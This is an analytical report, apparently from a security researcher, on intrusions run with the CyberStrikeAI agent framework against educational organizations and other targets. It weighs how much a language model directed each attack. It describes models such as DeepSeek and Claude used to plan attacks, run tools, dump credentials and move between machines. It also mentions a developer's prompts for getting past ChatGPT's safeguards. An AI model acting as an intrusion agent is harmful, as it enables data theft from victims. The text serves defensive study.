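| Interval of a few days | Unknown | Unknown |
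| Moving between computers and dumping credentials | Probably the model | Inferred; the amount of supervision is unknown |
| Choosing which database to export | Unknown | Unknown |

People did a large share of the work. The model started from a machine that a person had already taken over, and breaking in is often the hardest part of an intrusion. The model may also have had the results of the first day's reconnaissance, since an operator can paste notes into the goal. If so, its five hours of mapping built on a day of human work, and nobody knows how long it would have needed from scratch.

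Kaspersky's own statements describe a larger role for the AI. In the release that CNews published, Nikita Nazarov said the AI agent had let the attackers carry out the full attack chain and plan their next moves inside the networks. In a forecast on 30 November, which CNews also carried, Kaspersky wrote that the model plans the steps of an attack independently and that the attackers had automated the full chain from reconnaissance to the takeover of the domain. Four weeks earlier, the company had written only that the model *can* choose tools on its own. The forecast also leaves out the day of manual work. This may just be because a press office shortened a long account to two sentences. The Czech site Volný.cz describes the incident more accurately, saying that the AI automated the later phases, after the initial break-in.

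### How could Kaspersky know that a model chose the commands?

The model ran on a server that the victims never saw. CyberStrikeAI was open-source, so Kaspersky could read its code or install it in a laboratory to learn how such a server works, but that wouldn't show what these attackers did with the tool on a particular day.

The implant and its traffic are solid evidence that the attackers used CyberStrikeAI, but weaker evidence that the model directed the attack, because a C2 server normally lets its operator type commands too. A model probably took part, since the main reason to set up CyberStrikeAI is its connection to one, and attackers who only wanted to type commands could have used Sliver or another established C2 framework. The implant doesn't show how often the model was used.

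The first actions through the implant took two minutes. A person could hardly have typed the commands, read the output and responded in that time, but a script written in advance could have done it in seconds. Many attackers use such scripts because the first steps on a new machine are nearly always the same. The timing is therefore evidence against a person typing the commands, but it doesn't help to determine whether a model or a script issued them.

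A quick response to something unforeseen is a better sign that a model was involved. Microsoft relied on this sign in its analysis of the break-in at an internet provider, *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* (2026), the attackers diagnosed a blocked connection and built a way around it within minutes, and Microsoft argued that nobody could have scripted this in advance. Even so, Microsoft concluded only that CyberStrikeAI had assisted with parts of the operation.

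In the education case, the final hour is the most likely place to find this kind of behavior. The attackers moved between several computers and collected credentials from them. Each computer presumably held different accounts, so each step would have depended on the previous result. But a skilled person could also do this in an hour. The times of the individual commands would help distinguish an AI from a person. A person is unlikely to have written the commands if each one followed the previous output within a few seconds, for hours without a break. Bitdefender had such data for the attacks on UK schools and based its conclusion on gaps of less than a minute. The release and Help Net Security's article give only the length of whole stages.

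The text of the commands is another clue. Language models tend to write long commands with error handling and neatly labeled output, while a person in a hurry types short ones. Models may also repeat work they have already done, and Microsoft noticed duplicated effort in the attack on the internet provider. But a person can paste in a command that a chatbot wrote, and it looks the same on the victim's machine. Microsoft found similar command patterns and task names in seven other intrusions, though Infosecurity Magazine notes that none of them is a confirmed CyberStrikeAI operation. The Chinese comments in the scripts from the education attacks are also inconclusive, because either a Chinese-speaking person or a model instructed in Chinese could have written them.

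Data from the attackers' side would be much stronger evidence. CrowdStrike had some in the ARTEX case, in the form of recovered transcripts. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes how Amazon obtained its own through decoy sensors on the internet, some of which imitate the interfaces that programs use to send requests to popular language models. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, ARTEX agents sent these decoys requests that contained records of their own campaigns. An agent resends its history with each request, so a decoy that poses as a model can receive much of a campaign's record without anyone breaking into the attackers' server.

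Kaspersky knew when the CyberStrikeAI server restarted, so it evidently observed the server to some degree. It may not have had the server's logs, because outsiders can often detect a restart by contacting a server regularly. The release and Help Net Security's article don't mention any recovered conversation between the operator and the model. If Kaspersky had none, then its statement that the model "analyzes the results and decides what to do next" describes how the tool normally works. The attackers very probably used it that way.

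Another possibility is that the model proposed commands and the operator approved or corrected them. This would show up on the victim's machine mainly as delays, and there were many delays in the incident.

### How much of the time was the implant active?

The implant was reportedly active for a total of about six of the 72 to 96 hours between its installation and the takeover of the domain administrator accounts, or 6 to 8 percent of the time. This assumes that the final hour of activity came before the takeover. If it came afterwards, the share drops to between 5 and 7 percent.

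Given these percentages, the model's working speed could have made only a limited difference. If the model had done its six hours of work instantly, the attackers would have had the administrator accounts at most 8 percent sooner. If a person had needed 30 hours for the same steps, with the same gaps in between, the takeover would have come after four to five days instead of three to four. A university whose staff check security alerts once a week might well miss the attack at either speed.

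Waiting for a person could account for most of the remaining 66 to 90 hours. The server restarts that Kaspersky observed mostly fell within business hours in one time zone, which suggests that someone was working a regular day. If the model stopped whenever it needed a decision, and the operator was there for eight hours a day, the unattended hours would total 48 to 64, or more if the attack ran over a weekend.

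This explanation is hard to reconcile with an autonomous attack, because a model that can continue by itself does not need to stop in the evening. If activity stopped because the operator was away, the attack still depended on decisions that only the operator could make, or that the operator did not want to leave to the model.

Under other explanations, the model could have been more independent. The attackers may have been guessing passwords on their own hardware, which a language model does little to speed up. They may have spread out their actions to avoid attention. They may also have run out of access to a model, since providers limit how much each account can use. *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*, a Japanese @IT article on Microsoft's analysis of ARTEX, reports that the framework can switch to another provider or key when this happens, so its developer evidently expected the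 problem. The implant may also have done things that Kaspersky did not see, in which case six hours is too low.

### Was the attack faster than one run by people?

Security companies' 2026 reports on how quickly intruders work mostly cover intrusions from 2025. Sophos (2026) reported that attackers take 3.4 hours after entering an organization to reach its Active Directory server. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average "breakout time" of criminal groups at 29 minutes, with a record of 27 seconds. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds?* (2026) defines breakout time as the time between an attacker's first access to a system and the move to other machines. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median "dwell time", or how long intruders are in a network before anyone detects them, is 14 days.

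The periods start and stop at different events, as the table shows.

| Measurement | Length | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education case, from the implant | 3 to 4 days | Attackers install the implant | Attackers take over domain administrator accounts |
| Education case, from the first manual work | About 18 or 19 days | Attackers begin working on the SQL Server | Attackers take over domain administrator accounts |
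| Sophos, time to Active Directory | 3.4 hours | Attackers enter the organization | Attackers reach the Active Directory server |
| CrowdStrike, breakout time | 29 minutes | Attackers gain access to a system | Attackers move to another machine |
| Sophos, dwell time | 3 days | Intrusion begins | Defenders detect it |
| Mandiant, dwell time | 14 days | Intrusion begins | Defenders detect it |

Kaspersky counts its three to four days from a point when the attackers had already been in the network for more than two weeks and were familiar with the first machine. The other companies count from when the intruder gets in. Counted that way, the education attack took about two and a half weeks, and the attackers were quiet for most of that time.

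Sophos's 3.4 hours comes closest to a fair comparison, though reaching the Active Directory server is a much smaller achievement than controlling the domain. The attackers in the education case began mapping the domain soon after they installed the implant and finished about five hours later. Mapping a domain normally means querying the Active Directory server, so they may have been about as quick as the attackers in Sophos's cases if the count starts at the implant, although they took more than two weeks from their first day.

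The attack looks slower when compared with CrowdStrike's figures, in which the average criminal group needed half an hour to move to another computer. Help Net Security reports such movement only in the final stage, days after the installation. The release in CNews says the attackers put the implant on "devices", so they may have reached a second machine earlier if it is describing this incident and not the attacks in general. CrowdStrike's figure also covers only financially motivated groups, and it necessarily leaves out intruders who never moved to another machine.

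Dwell time is a poor measure of an attack's speed because it depends on the defenders as much as on the attackers, and it can be long simply because a spy stayed hidden. Sophos's median of three days is therefore not comparable with Kaspersky's three to four, although the figures are close. Mandiant attributes the rise in dwell time from 11 to 14 days largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean IT workers who take jobs at foreign companies. Sophos credits part of its lower figure to faster responses by defenders. Neither the release nor Help Net Security's article mentions when anyone first noticed the intruders in the education case.

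The figures are not a purely human baseline either, and the companies disagree about how much difference AI had already made. CrowdStrike reported an 89 percent rise in AI-enabled attacks and wrote that AI was speeding attackers up. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) argued that AI had made no meaningful difference in 2025 except in phishing and other scams. If Sophos is right, its 3.4 hours mostly reflect people working with ordinary tools. According to SecurityBrief UK, the 2025 edition gave a median of 11 hours between an attacker's first movement and the attempt to breach Active Directory. If Sophos is right about AI and measured the same thing both times, human attackers became about three times as fast in one year with little help from AI. A fast intrusion in 2026 is therefore not enough to show that the attacker used AI.

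Mandiant also found that some groups that break into networks now pass their access directly to a partner, sometimes in less than 30 seconds. If the two-week pause in the education case was a handover between two groups, it took far longer than that.

Other attacks with AI have been much quicker. @IT reports that in Microsoft's cases involving ARTEX, one attacker gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organization. Another began searching public code for leaked credentials and, five minutes later, stole data from a cloud service that stores keys. These times aren't directly comparable with Kaspersky's, because cloud accounts differ from a Windows domain and one leaked key can give access to a great deal. But they suggest that the education attack took days for some reason other than the time a model needs to generate the next command.

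Kaspersky's researchers said that what was new about the attacks was their speed and ease, according to Help Net Security's paraphrase. The figures don't support the claim about speed for the intrusion as a whole. It is more plausible for the hours when the implant was active, especially the last, when the attackers went through several computers and exported a database. But experienced, well-prepared people can also work that fast. A convincing test would need to measure how long a person takes in the same network, or at least in many similar ones.

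### Labor, number of targets and skill

Using a model can save the operator a lot of work even if the attack lasts just as many days. Suppose that a person would have needed the same six hours at the keyboard, and that with the model the operator spent half an hour setting goals and reading summaries. That would save five and a half hours on one victim and 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks, on 20. The half hour is a guess, because Kaspersky's release doesn't describe how closely anyone supervised the model. An operator who watched every command for six hours would have saved very little. Still, the incident is better evidence for saved labor than for any other benefit, because the saving requires only that the model did the routine work, which is what the tool is for. The model saved no work on the first day, when the attackers did everything by hand.

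Saving labor can let attackers take on more victims. The ARTEX campaign that CrowdStrike described is a better example of this than the education attacks. It went after about 18 targets a day from a single controller, though CrowdStrike could confirm a break-in at only a few of them. Some high-volume activity also doesn't need AI. In another ARTEX campaign, @IT reports, attackers made more than 151,000 failed login attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute, which a simple program can do. For the education attacks, the number of targets per person can't be calculated because the numbers of victims and operators are unknown. If the attackers broke into every organization by hand, as they did in the reconstructed incident, that work would also have limited how many victims they could take on.

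It is harder to judge whether AI lets less skilled people carry out such attacks. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reported CrowdStrike's warning that low-skilled hackers were likely to become much more dangerous over the following 12 months. This is plausible, because an attacker who has never heard of Kerberoasting can ask for the passwords of service accounts and leave the method to the model. But the education case isn't an example of this. The attackers could work through a compromised database server by hand and prepare their own tools there, so at least one of them had some skill. If they had bought their access from a more capable group, the people who ran the framework might have been beginners. To show that a model had replaced skill, investigators would need to find an operator who clearly could not have done the work alone.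 Transcripts could reveal this, but traces on the victim's computers are unlikely to, because a good command looks the same whether or not the person who asked for it understands it.

The "ease" in the researchers' claim could mean less work or less skill. The incident offers some evidence that AI reduced the work involved, but very little that it reduced the skill required.

### What Kaspersky expects next

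According to Help Net Security, Kaspersky's researchers expect better models to bring more advanced techniques. They also expect operators to spend less time setting tasks and more time monitoring the model. Monitoring still takes time, so this change would shorten an attack only if the model could keep working while the operator was away. If future attacks still use a framework like CyberStrikeAI but no longer include days of inactivity, the model has probably taken over decisions that used to wait for a person.

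Eugene Kaspersky, the company's founder and chief executive, admitted on 23 November that he had underestimated the pace of change, according to Volný.cz's summary of his column in the Russian magazine *Expert*. In 2025 he predicted that attacks using AI would increase markedly over the next five years, and he says this began to happen in less than two. He had also believed that a language model could do no serious harm unless someone gave it access to the proverbial red button, but he changed his mind because people now give AI agents permission to run programs and change files. The column is an opinion piece by someone with a company to promote, so his "less than two years" is an impression, not a measurement. The education attacks do fit it, since they are a real case of a model being used in an intrusion.

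In its 30 November forecast for 2027, Kaspersky expects attacks with AI agents to become commonplace, with a person setting the goal and the agent working out how to achieve it. The company had just described the same division of work in the education attacks, so the main change it predicts is that such attacks will become more frequent. Kaspersky also expects agents to write phishing emails and change tactics in real time. If they do, break-ins may need less manual work than they did in the education attacks.

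The same forecast predicts that attackers will rely more on open models that run on ordinary hardware. They would then no longer need an outside provider, so they could start more easily, their use of AI would be harder to notice, and they would face fewer interruptions from quotas and closed accounts. Vladislav Tushkanov, who leads Kaspersky's machine learning research group, warned that precise predictions even a year ahead had become almost impossible because things that used to take years now take weeks.

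In the column, Eugene Kaspersky argues that no system is completely secure, so defenders have to make an intrusion so expensive and complicated that it isn't worth the attacker's trouble. Cheaper labor for attackers makes this harder. The records of a small college might be worth half an hour of a skilled intruder's time even if they aren't worth several days.

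## Who carried out the attacks, and why against education?

Kaspersky has not linked the attacks to a known group or confirmed that one operator ran all the infrastructure it found. The clues make a Chinese-speaking operator likely, but they are much weaker evidence of where that person was or who they worked for. Nobody has established a motive.

### The clues

The attackers' scripts contained comments (notes in the code for human readers) written in Chinese. This suggests that whoever wrote the scripts knew Chinese, but attackers often copy scripts from public code collections and leave the comments in. A language model instructed in Chinese could also have written them, and comments are easy to fake. Comments that mentioned something specific to the attack, such as a victim's server, would be stronger evidence because the attackers couldn't have copied them from elsewhere. The press accounts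 don't quote any of the comments, and Nikita Nazarov said in *Kaspersky, eğitim kurumlarına yönelik yapay zeka ajanlı saldırıları ortaya çıkardı* that they were not enough to establish the attackers' identity or location.

According to Help Net Security, the attackers also used dnslog, a Chinese service that hackers use to check whether a server has carried out an instruction. Some flaws let an outsider give a server an instruction without seeing the result. To test for one, the hacker tells the server to look up a unique web address supplied by dnslog, which records the lookup if it happens. English-language services do the same job, so someone who chooses dnslog probably reads Chinese. But some published testing scripts have a dnslog address built in, so the attackers could have used it without choosing it.

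The C2 servers restarted mostly during business hours in the UTC+8 time zone. Unlike the other clues, this pattern wouldn't come from a downloaded script. The zone covers all of China, as well as Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines, Western Australia and part of Siberia. Nine to five in UTC+8 is also 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. in Peru, so an attacker anywhere who preferred to work while people in western Latin America slept could leave a similar pattern.

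The restart times are stronger evidence if there were many restarts, but the press accounts don't give the number. An eight-hour window covers a third of the day. If servers restarted at random times, at least three out of five restarts would fall inside the window about 21 percent of the time, but at least 15 out of 20 would do so only about once in 6,000 tries. A coincidental match becomes more likely if an analyst tries several time zones and keeps the best one.

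Kaspersky's researchers treat the use of CyberStrikeAI as an indirect clue that the attackers speak Chinese, since the tool came out of the Chinese cybersecurity community and is well known there. But anyone could download it, so the strength of the clue depends on how much more likely Chinese speakers are to use it than other attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese speakers are 30 percent of the people who might break into a university and are four times as likely as the rest to use CyberStrikeAI. Finding the tool then raises the probability of a Chinese-speaking attacker from 30 to 63 percent. If the tool becomes popular abroad and Chinese speakers are only twice as likely to use it, the probability rises only to 46 percent.

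Someone who collects Chinese hacking tools may also end up with Chinese comments and dnslog addresses, whatever language they speak. Three of the four clues could have this single cause, so counting them as three separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake. Collecting tools wouldn't explain the restarts, so they may be the best clue if there were enough of them. A Chinese-speaking operator is still the simplest explanation for all four clues, and none of them points to anyone else.

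### Language, country and government

A Chinese-speaking operator does not necessarily work for the Chinese state. A criminal in Malaysia and a government contractor in Chengdu could leave the same comments and use the same services. Help Net Security put the education attacks and the ARTEX campaign together under a headline about "Chinese-linked attacks". CrowdStrike connected the ARTEX campaign to a China-nexus espionage group, whose targets included foreign ministries and US defense companies, but Kaspersky did not connect the education attacks to any such group.

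Governments sometimes identify attackers more specifically than security companies do. In the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), ten agencies from seven countries blamed hackers linked to the Chinese government and named Integrity Technology Group as a company that had enabled them. Such agencies can use intercepted communications and court orders, which security companies usually can't.

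Kaspersky does name groups in other cases. In December 2026 it attributed the use of three backdoors, programs that give hidden remote access, to a Chinese-speaking group called CoughingDown. The victims were in Russia and Belarus and included educational organizations. According to CNews, the attackers used two of the backdoors, EAGERBEE and ShadowRelay, together in about a third of the cases, and used the remaining one to install them. The attribution wasn't straightforward, because several Chinese-speaking groups share EAGERBEE. *Chinese-speaking hackers spied on dozens of organizations in Russia and Belarus* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that several groups may have worked together. An open-source tool like CyberStrikeAI rules out far fewer suspects than malware that only a few groups have.

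Two servers running CyberStrikeAI may have nothing in common except the software, so shared software doesn't show that one operator ran all the servers in the education attacks. An operator's habits are better evidence. Two researchers at Dakota State University, Adam Dorian Wong and Cody Welu, relied on habits to find the new servers of LapDogs, a network that Chinese state hackers use to hide where their attacks come from. Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026) describes how they searched an archive of openly readable web folders for a file name they had seen on an old server. One exact match led them to two more servers, and those led to another three. The old and new servers also ran web services on unusual ports, such as 93 and 18095.

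This kind of evidence can show who set up the servers, but someone else may have attacked from them. Cisco Talos believes the group behind LapDogs builds relay networks for other hacking groups to use. If the attackers in the education case rented or shared their servers, the restarts might reflect the working day of whoever maintained them.

### What might the attackers have wanted?

The exported database is the best reported clue to the motive in the incident Kaspersky reconstructed. It suggests that the attackers wanted data, or at least thought it worth taking. In earlier guidance, Zawya's *Continuous learning*, Kaspersky manager Yuraisha Mari gave three reasons for attacks on education: personal and financial information, scientific research and the importance of keeping teaching going. The need to keep teaching going helps criminals who demand a ransom, but the press accounts mention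 no ransom demand in this incident.

The value of personal data would explain the export well. A student records system may hold names, birth dates, identity numbers and payment details for everyone who has enrolled in the past 20 years, and criminals can sell such records or threaten to publish them. Spies might also want them, for example to find the children of officials, so the export doesn't show whether the attackers were criminals or spies.

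Research is a common reason for spying on universities. In the first quarter of 2026, the security company CYFIRMA observed 25 campaigns by advanced persistent threat (APT) groups, which are skilled attackers who pursue chosen targets. Five of the campaigns included education among their targets. All five looked state-sponsored, and China-linked groups led the activity, according to VPNCentral's *Education sector faces a rise in state espionage* (2026). This seems to fit the clues from Kaspersky's case, though the six countries with the most victims were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, South Korea and Germany, and the attackers concentrated on web applications, email servers and file servers. Researchers tend to keep drafts and correspondence in email and files, while a university's SQL databases more often hold administrative records, so the export in Kaspersky's case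 is slight evidence that the attackers wanted personal data rather than research.

The attackers could also have planned to sell their access. That would explain why they worked to get a domain administrator account, which would sell for more than access to a single server. But a seller doesn't need to export a database, except perhaps to prove the access is real or to make extra money.

The attackers may instead have been practicing. A college in a distant country is a fairly safe place to try out a new tool, and they switched from manual work to CyberStrikeAI partway through. This explanation is hard to test because almost any behavior fits it. Even stealing a database would be part of a full rehearsal.

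Weak defenses could explain why the attackers chose education, whatever their motive. Sophos (2025) wrote that cybercriminals see schools as "soft targets", often short of money and staff but full of sensitive data. Dray Agha of Huntress told ITPro much the same about educational institutions, which run large networks with limited resources.

The geography also suggests opportunism. Educational organizations in several African and Latin American countries seem unlikely to have research or a political interest in common, but they may well use the same student records software or make the same mistake in setting up a database. Attackers who search the internet for one weakness would find victims scattered like this. Opportunistic data theft therefore seems the most plausible explanation, though there is little evidence for it.

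### How often do attackers hit schools and universities?

Attacks on education are very common if the count includes failed ones. The UK government's 2025/2026 survey, as summarized by VPNCentral, found that 98 percent of higher education institutions and 73 percent of secondary schools had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, compared with 43 percent of businesses. These figures include phishing emails, which a university with 20,000 mailboxes is almost certain to receive. Phishing emails reached 96 percent of the affected colleges and universities.

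Serious attacks are much rarer. CYFIRMA counted 54 confirmed ransomware victims in education worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, down from 72 in the previous quarter. Comparitech's *Q1 - Q3 ransomware roundup* (2025) found that confirmed ransomware attacks on education exposed just over 227,200 records in the first nine months of 2025. Nearly 40 percent of those records came from two victims, a US school district and Tokai University in Japan. The total will probably grow, because institutions can take months to work out whose data they lost.

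Sophos' *Identity-Based Attacks Are Responsible for 85% of Ransomware in Education* (2026) put the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack in education at $2.26 million. Attackers used methods such as phishing and stolen or guessed passwords in 85 percent of cases, compared with 79 percent across all sectors. The figures come from Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Education 2026* (2026), a survey of 226 IT and security leaders in 17 countries. All of them worked for organizations that ransomware had already hit, so the survey can't show how common such attacks are.

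Figures for education in Latin America and Africa are scarce, and most regional statistics cover all sectors together. In 2025, Kaspersky recorded ransomware attacks on 8.13 percent of organizations in Latin America and 7.62 percent in Africa, the highest and third-highest shares of any region, according to CNews' *APT-группы начали активно атаковать организации в Африке* (2026). In the first half of 2026, the African figure was 5.2 percent. Kaspersky also reported that APT groups had become much more active in Africa in 2025 and 2026, but mostly against government, telecommunications and energy. If the education attacks were espionage, their targets were unusual for the region.

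Kaspersky's products blocked 592 million attempted infections in Latin America between September 2025 and September 2026, 18 percent fewer than a year earlier. El Comercio's *Latinoamérica registró 592 millones de ataques de malware en un año* lists the four sectors with the largest shares, from government with 27.3 percent to health care with 8.3 percent. Education is not among them, so its share was probably no more than 8.3 percent. ebizLatam's *El 43% de los estudiantes online en Latam sufrió incidentes de ciberseguridad* (2026), published the same day as Kaspersky's analysis, covers incidents that online students experienced themselves, not intrusions into university networks.

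### Does the list of victims reflect Kaspersky's customers?

Kaspersky bases many of its statistics on telemetry, the reports that its products send from customers' machines. Kaspersky (2026), for example, uses telemetry for Africa, Turkey and the Middle East. The company seems to have detected the education attacks in a similar way, since CNews reports that Kaspersky's endpoint and network products picked up signs of the intrusions. At least some of the victims therefore probably used those products.

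Those products are now rare in the United States. In 2024 the US Commerce Department banned new sales of Kaspersky software from July and updates from the end of September, arguing that the Russian government could use the company to spy on or sabotage American computers. Kaspersky denied that it was a threat. If the same attackers had broken into a college in Ohio, Kaspersky would probably not have seen it. "Latin America and Africa" may therefore describe only the part of the campaign that Kaspersky could see. A list of targets from the attackers' own server would largely avoid this problem, because it would include organizations that use other security products or none.

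Attackers using AI were evidently interested in other sectors in Latin America besides education. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analyzed AI-assisted intrusions at a transportation organization, federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador.

Kaspersky's customer base doesn't easily explain why all the reported victims were educational. According to its sector figures, the company also protects government bodies, factories and shops in Latin America. If a tenth of the organizations it could observe were educational and the attackers chose at random, the chance that three victims would all be educational would be one in 1,000. But the number of victims is unknown, and attackers looking for a flaw in one piece of school software would also hit only educational organizations, even if they had no particular interest in schools.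 Kaspersky may also have found victims in other sectors and left them out.

### The 3AM attack on UK schools

Bitdefender confirmed that the September 2026 attack on UK schools came from 3AM, but could not identify an AI tool. 3AM is a ransomware group that develops an encryption program and leases it to affiliates, who carry out the break-ins and share the proceeds. The motive was therefore almost certainly money. Coker (2026) reports in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* that the attackers also stole financial data.

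The schools looked like easy targets. ITPro reports a list of 47 systems, about 21 of them servers, including eight domain controllers. Ten workstations still ran Windows 10, which Microsoft stopped supporting in October 2025, and one domain controller ran the even older Windows Server 2012 R2.

The schools' network began as several separate domains, so taking over one would not normally give an attacker access to the others. The attacker connected them by creating domain trusts, which let accounts from one domain log in to another. A trust works only if every setting is right on both sides. In Bitdefender's report, *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu argues that an AI model suits this work because the solution comes from reading an error message and trying again. He calls this an interpretation, not a finding.

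His evidence from timing is stronger. Nine retries each came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Before the retries began on 13 September, the commands were simpler and two to 16 minutes apart, which looks like a person reading the output and deciding what to do. The attacker's scripts also had numbered revisions and labeled their own output, which again points to a model.

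Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so it couldn't identify the model or rule out that a person was copying text between a chatbot and the victim's network. The tool is known in Kaspersky's case, which makes that case better evidence that the attackers had an AI system, although Bitdefender's case provides better evidence of how one behaved.

3AM leases its encryption program only to affiliates, so finding the program narrows the list of suspects much more than finding open-source software does. But Bitdefender has not named the affiliate that broke in. Ransomware attackers also must contact their victims to get paid, while someone who quietly copies a database doesn't have to.

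Neither company has reported a connection between the two cases. The UK attacker searched for the names of other schools, but the press accounts don't mention the attackers in Africa and Latin America doing the same. Such a search would suggest that they wanted educational organizations in particular.

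## Where did CyberStrikeAI come from, and who else has used it?

A developer in China who goes by Ed1s0nZ created CyberStrikeAI and put the code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software, on 8 November 2025. By the end of January it was running on a server that a Russian-speaking criminal used to attack firewalls around the world. The security company ThreatBook bought the tool in September 2026 and withdrew the free version on 26 November, but this did not remove copies people had already downloaded.

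### The developer and the Chinese state

Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, looked into Ed1s0nZ's GitHub account in early 2026 and judged that the developer has "some ties to the Chinese government". It pointed to two events in particular. On 19 December 2025, Ed1s0nZ submitted CyberStrikeAI to the Starlink Project, a collection of security tools run by the Chinese company Knownsec. On 5 January 2026, Ed1s0nZ's profile page was updated by the developer to mention a "Level 2" individual prize from the 2024 reward program of CNNVD, a Chinese national database of software vulnerabilities. The developer later removed the mention.

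Knownsec and CNNVD both have connections to Chinese intelligence. More than 12,000 internal Knownsec documents leaked in late 2025, and the security company DomainTools described Knownsec as a "state-aligned cyber contractor" that works for the army and the Ministry of State Security, according to The Hacker News (2026). The same ministry oversees CNNVD. Researchers at the security company Bitsight have described how the reward program can give the state information about vulnerabilities before they are made public.

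These connections are real but weak. A developer who wanted users would have good reason to submit a tool to a well-known public collection, whoever ran it. The award was for 2024, and CyberStrikeAI appeared in November 2025, so the prize was probably for reporting vulnerabilities, not for this tool. Neither event shows that a ministry ordered, paid for or used CyberStrikeAI. Team Cymru also becomes more certain about the deleted award. It first writes that the developer was "potentially" covering up the tie, but later writes in its outlook that the deletion "points to an active effort" to do so. The developer may have deleted it only to avoid putting off foreign users.

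Neither Team Cymru nor The Hacker News quotes a reply from Ed1s0nZ to these claims, though the developer has made a general statement that "everything shared here is purely for research and learning". The Hacker News lists other projects on the account, including a ransomware program and prompts for getting around ChatGPT's safeguards, but also a program that warns a company when phone or identity card numbers leak from its databases.

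Team Cymru thought it highly likely that Chinese state hackers would adopt the tool. The detailed cases published since then don't confirm this. One involved a Russian-speaking criminal, and investigators haven't attributed the others to any known group.

### Who has used it?

Investigators have described four campaigns in some detail, including the attacks on educational organizations. They found the tool in a different way each time.

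| Campaign | Date | Reported targets | Operator | Evidence of CyberStrikeAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | 11 January to 18 February 2026 | More than 600 devices in 55 countries | Russian speaker seeking money | Tool running on the attacker's server |
| Educational organizations | September and October 2026 | Organizations in Latin America and Africa | Unknown, probably a Chinese speaker | Implant and its network traffic |
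| Japan | October 2026 | At least 19 organizations | Unknown, worked in simplified Chinese | The attackers' own installation |
| Internet provider | Disclosed 1 December 2026 | One provider | Unknown | Victim's machines contacted a server showing the tool's console |

Other reports are less detailed. India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned financial and cryptocurrency organizations about a group called Crafty Falcon, which had attacked them with several AI tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine, CyberStrikeAI was one of those tools.

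### The firewall campaign

In February 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team disclosed that an attacker had taken over more than 600 FortiGate devices, which are firewalls made by Fortinet. These firewalls sit between an organization's network and the internet, and many also let employees connect from home.

*CyberStrikeAI* (Rafati, 2026) reports that the attacker did this without exploiting any flaw in the devices. The firewalls' management pages were open to the internet, and only a weak password protected them. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, called these "fundamental security gaps that AI helped an unsophisticated actor exploit at scale".

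The attacker copied the firewalls' configuration files, which held passwords and information about the networks behind them. The attacker used these to get inside some of the networks and ran DCSync to copy password data for whole domains. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which suggests preparation for ransomware, since victims who can restore their files have less reason to pay. The attacker used DeepSeek to turn scan results into attack plans, and Anthropic's Claude to assess weaknesses and run tools.

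This campaign offers better, though mixed, evidence than the education case on whether AI can make up for a lack of skill. An operator whom Amazon considered unsophisticated obtained the passwords of entire domains. But the attacker's own notes record repeated failures at anything beyond the simplest methods, and the attacker abandoned well-defended networks for easier ones. Rafati quotes a researcher, publishing as Cyber and Ramen, who thought the models had mainly let one person handle more targets.

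It is less clear how much of this CyberStrikeAI did. Amazon had published the address of the attacker's server, and Team Cymru found a CyberStrikeAI banner, the text a service sends to anyone who connects, for that address in its own internet scan records. Traffic records showed the same address contacting FortiGate devices. The tool and the attack therefore shared a server, but that server also held programs the attacker had built, including ARXON, which passed scan results to the language models, and CHECKER2, which scanned many targets at once. Team Cymru last saw the CyberStrikeAI banner on 30 January, 19 days before the campaign ended. The Hacker News went further than this evidence when it wrote that the attacker had used CyberStrikeAI "to execute the attacks".

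Between 20 January and 26 February, Team Cymru also found the tool on servers at 21 addresses: nine in China, six in Singapore, three in the United States and one each in Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. It had seen few around the time of the tool's release, so it concluded that operational use was rising sharply. But 21 is the total for more than five weeks, and Team Cymru detected only five of the addresses on the last day. In its report, it links only the server in Switzerland to an attack. The others could have belonged to criminals, penetration testers or people trying out the tool.

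Kaspersky's researchers treated the use of CyberStrikeAI as a hint that the operator in the education case spoke Chinese. The Russian-speaking attacker's use of the same tool slightly weakens that hint. Sixteen of the 21 servers were in China, Singapore or Hong Kong, which somewhat supports the researchers' inference, although anyone can rent a server there.

### The campaign in Japan

On 23 October 2026, TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, published its analysis of three exposed servers that attackers had used against Japan. One held the CyberStrikeAI installation with 44 agents. The installation had checked 19 organizations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and The Hacker News reports that the operator also targeted Taiwan and Hong Kong. It could generate forms and fake login pages in Japanese, so the operator may not have needed to know the language.

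TrendAI confirmed a serious compromise at only some of the 19 organizations. For many, it found no evidence that the attackers had broken in or stolen anything, according to Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026). The software wrote reports on all 19, so a report is weak evidence that an attack succeeded.

The other two servers belonged to attackers who relied less on AI. The first attacker led the attack personally and used a language model to plan and to write tools. That attacker got into a mapping server that still had its default login details, and stole land records, business records, Windows credentials and email data. The second attacker used AI only to help write scripts, as far as TrendAI could tell from their style. This attacker was experienced and had run at least six campaigns between January and October.

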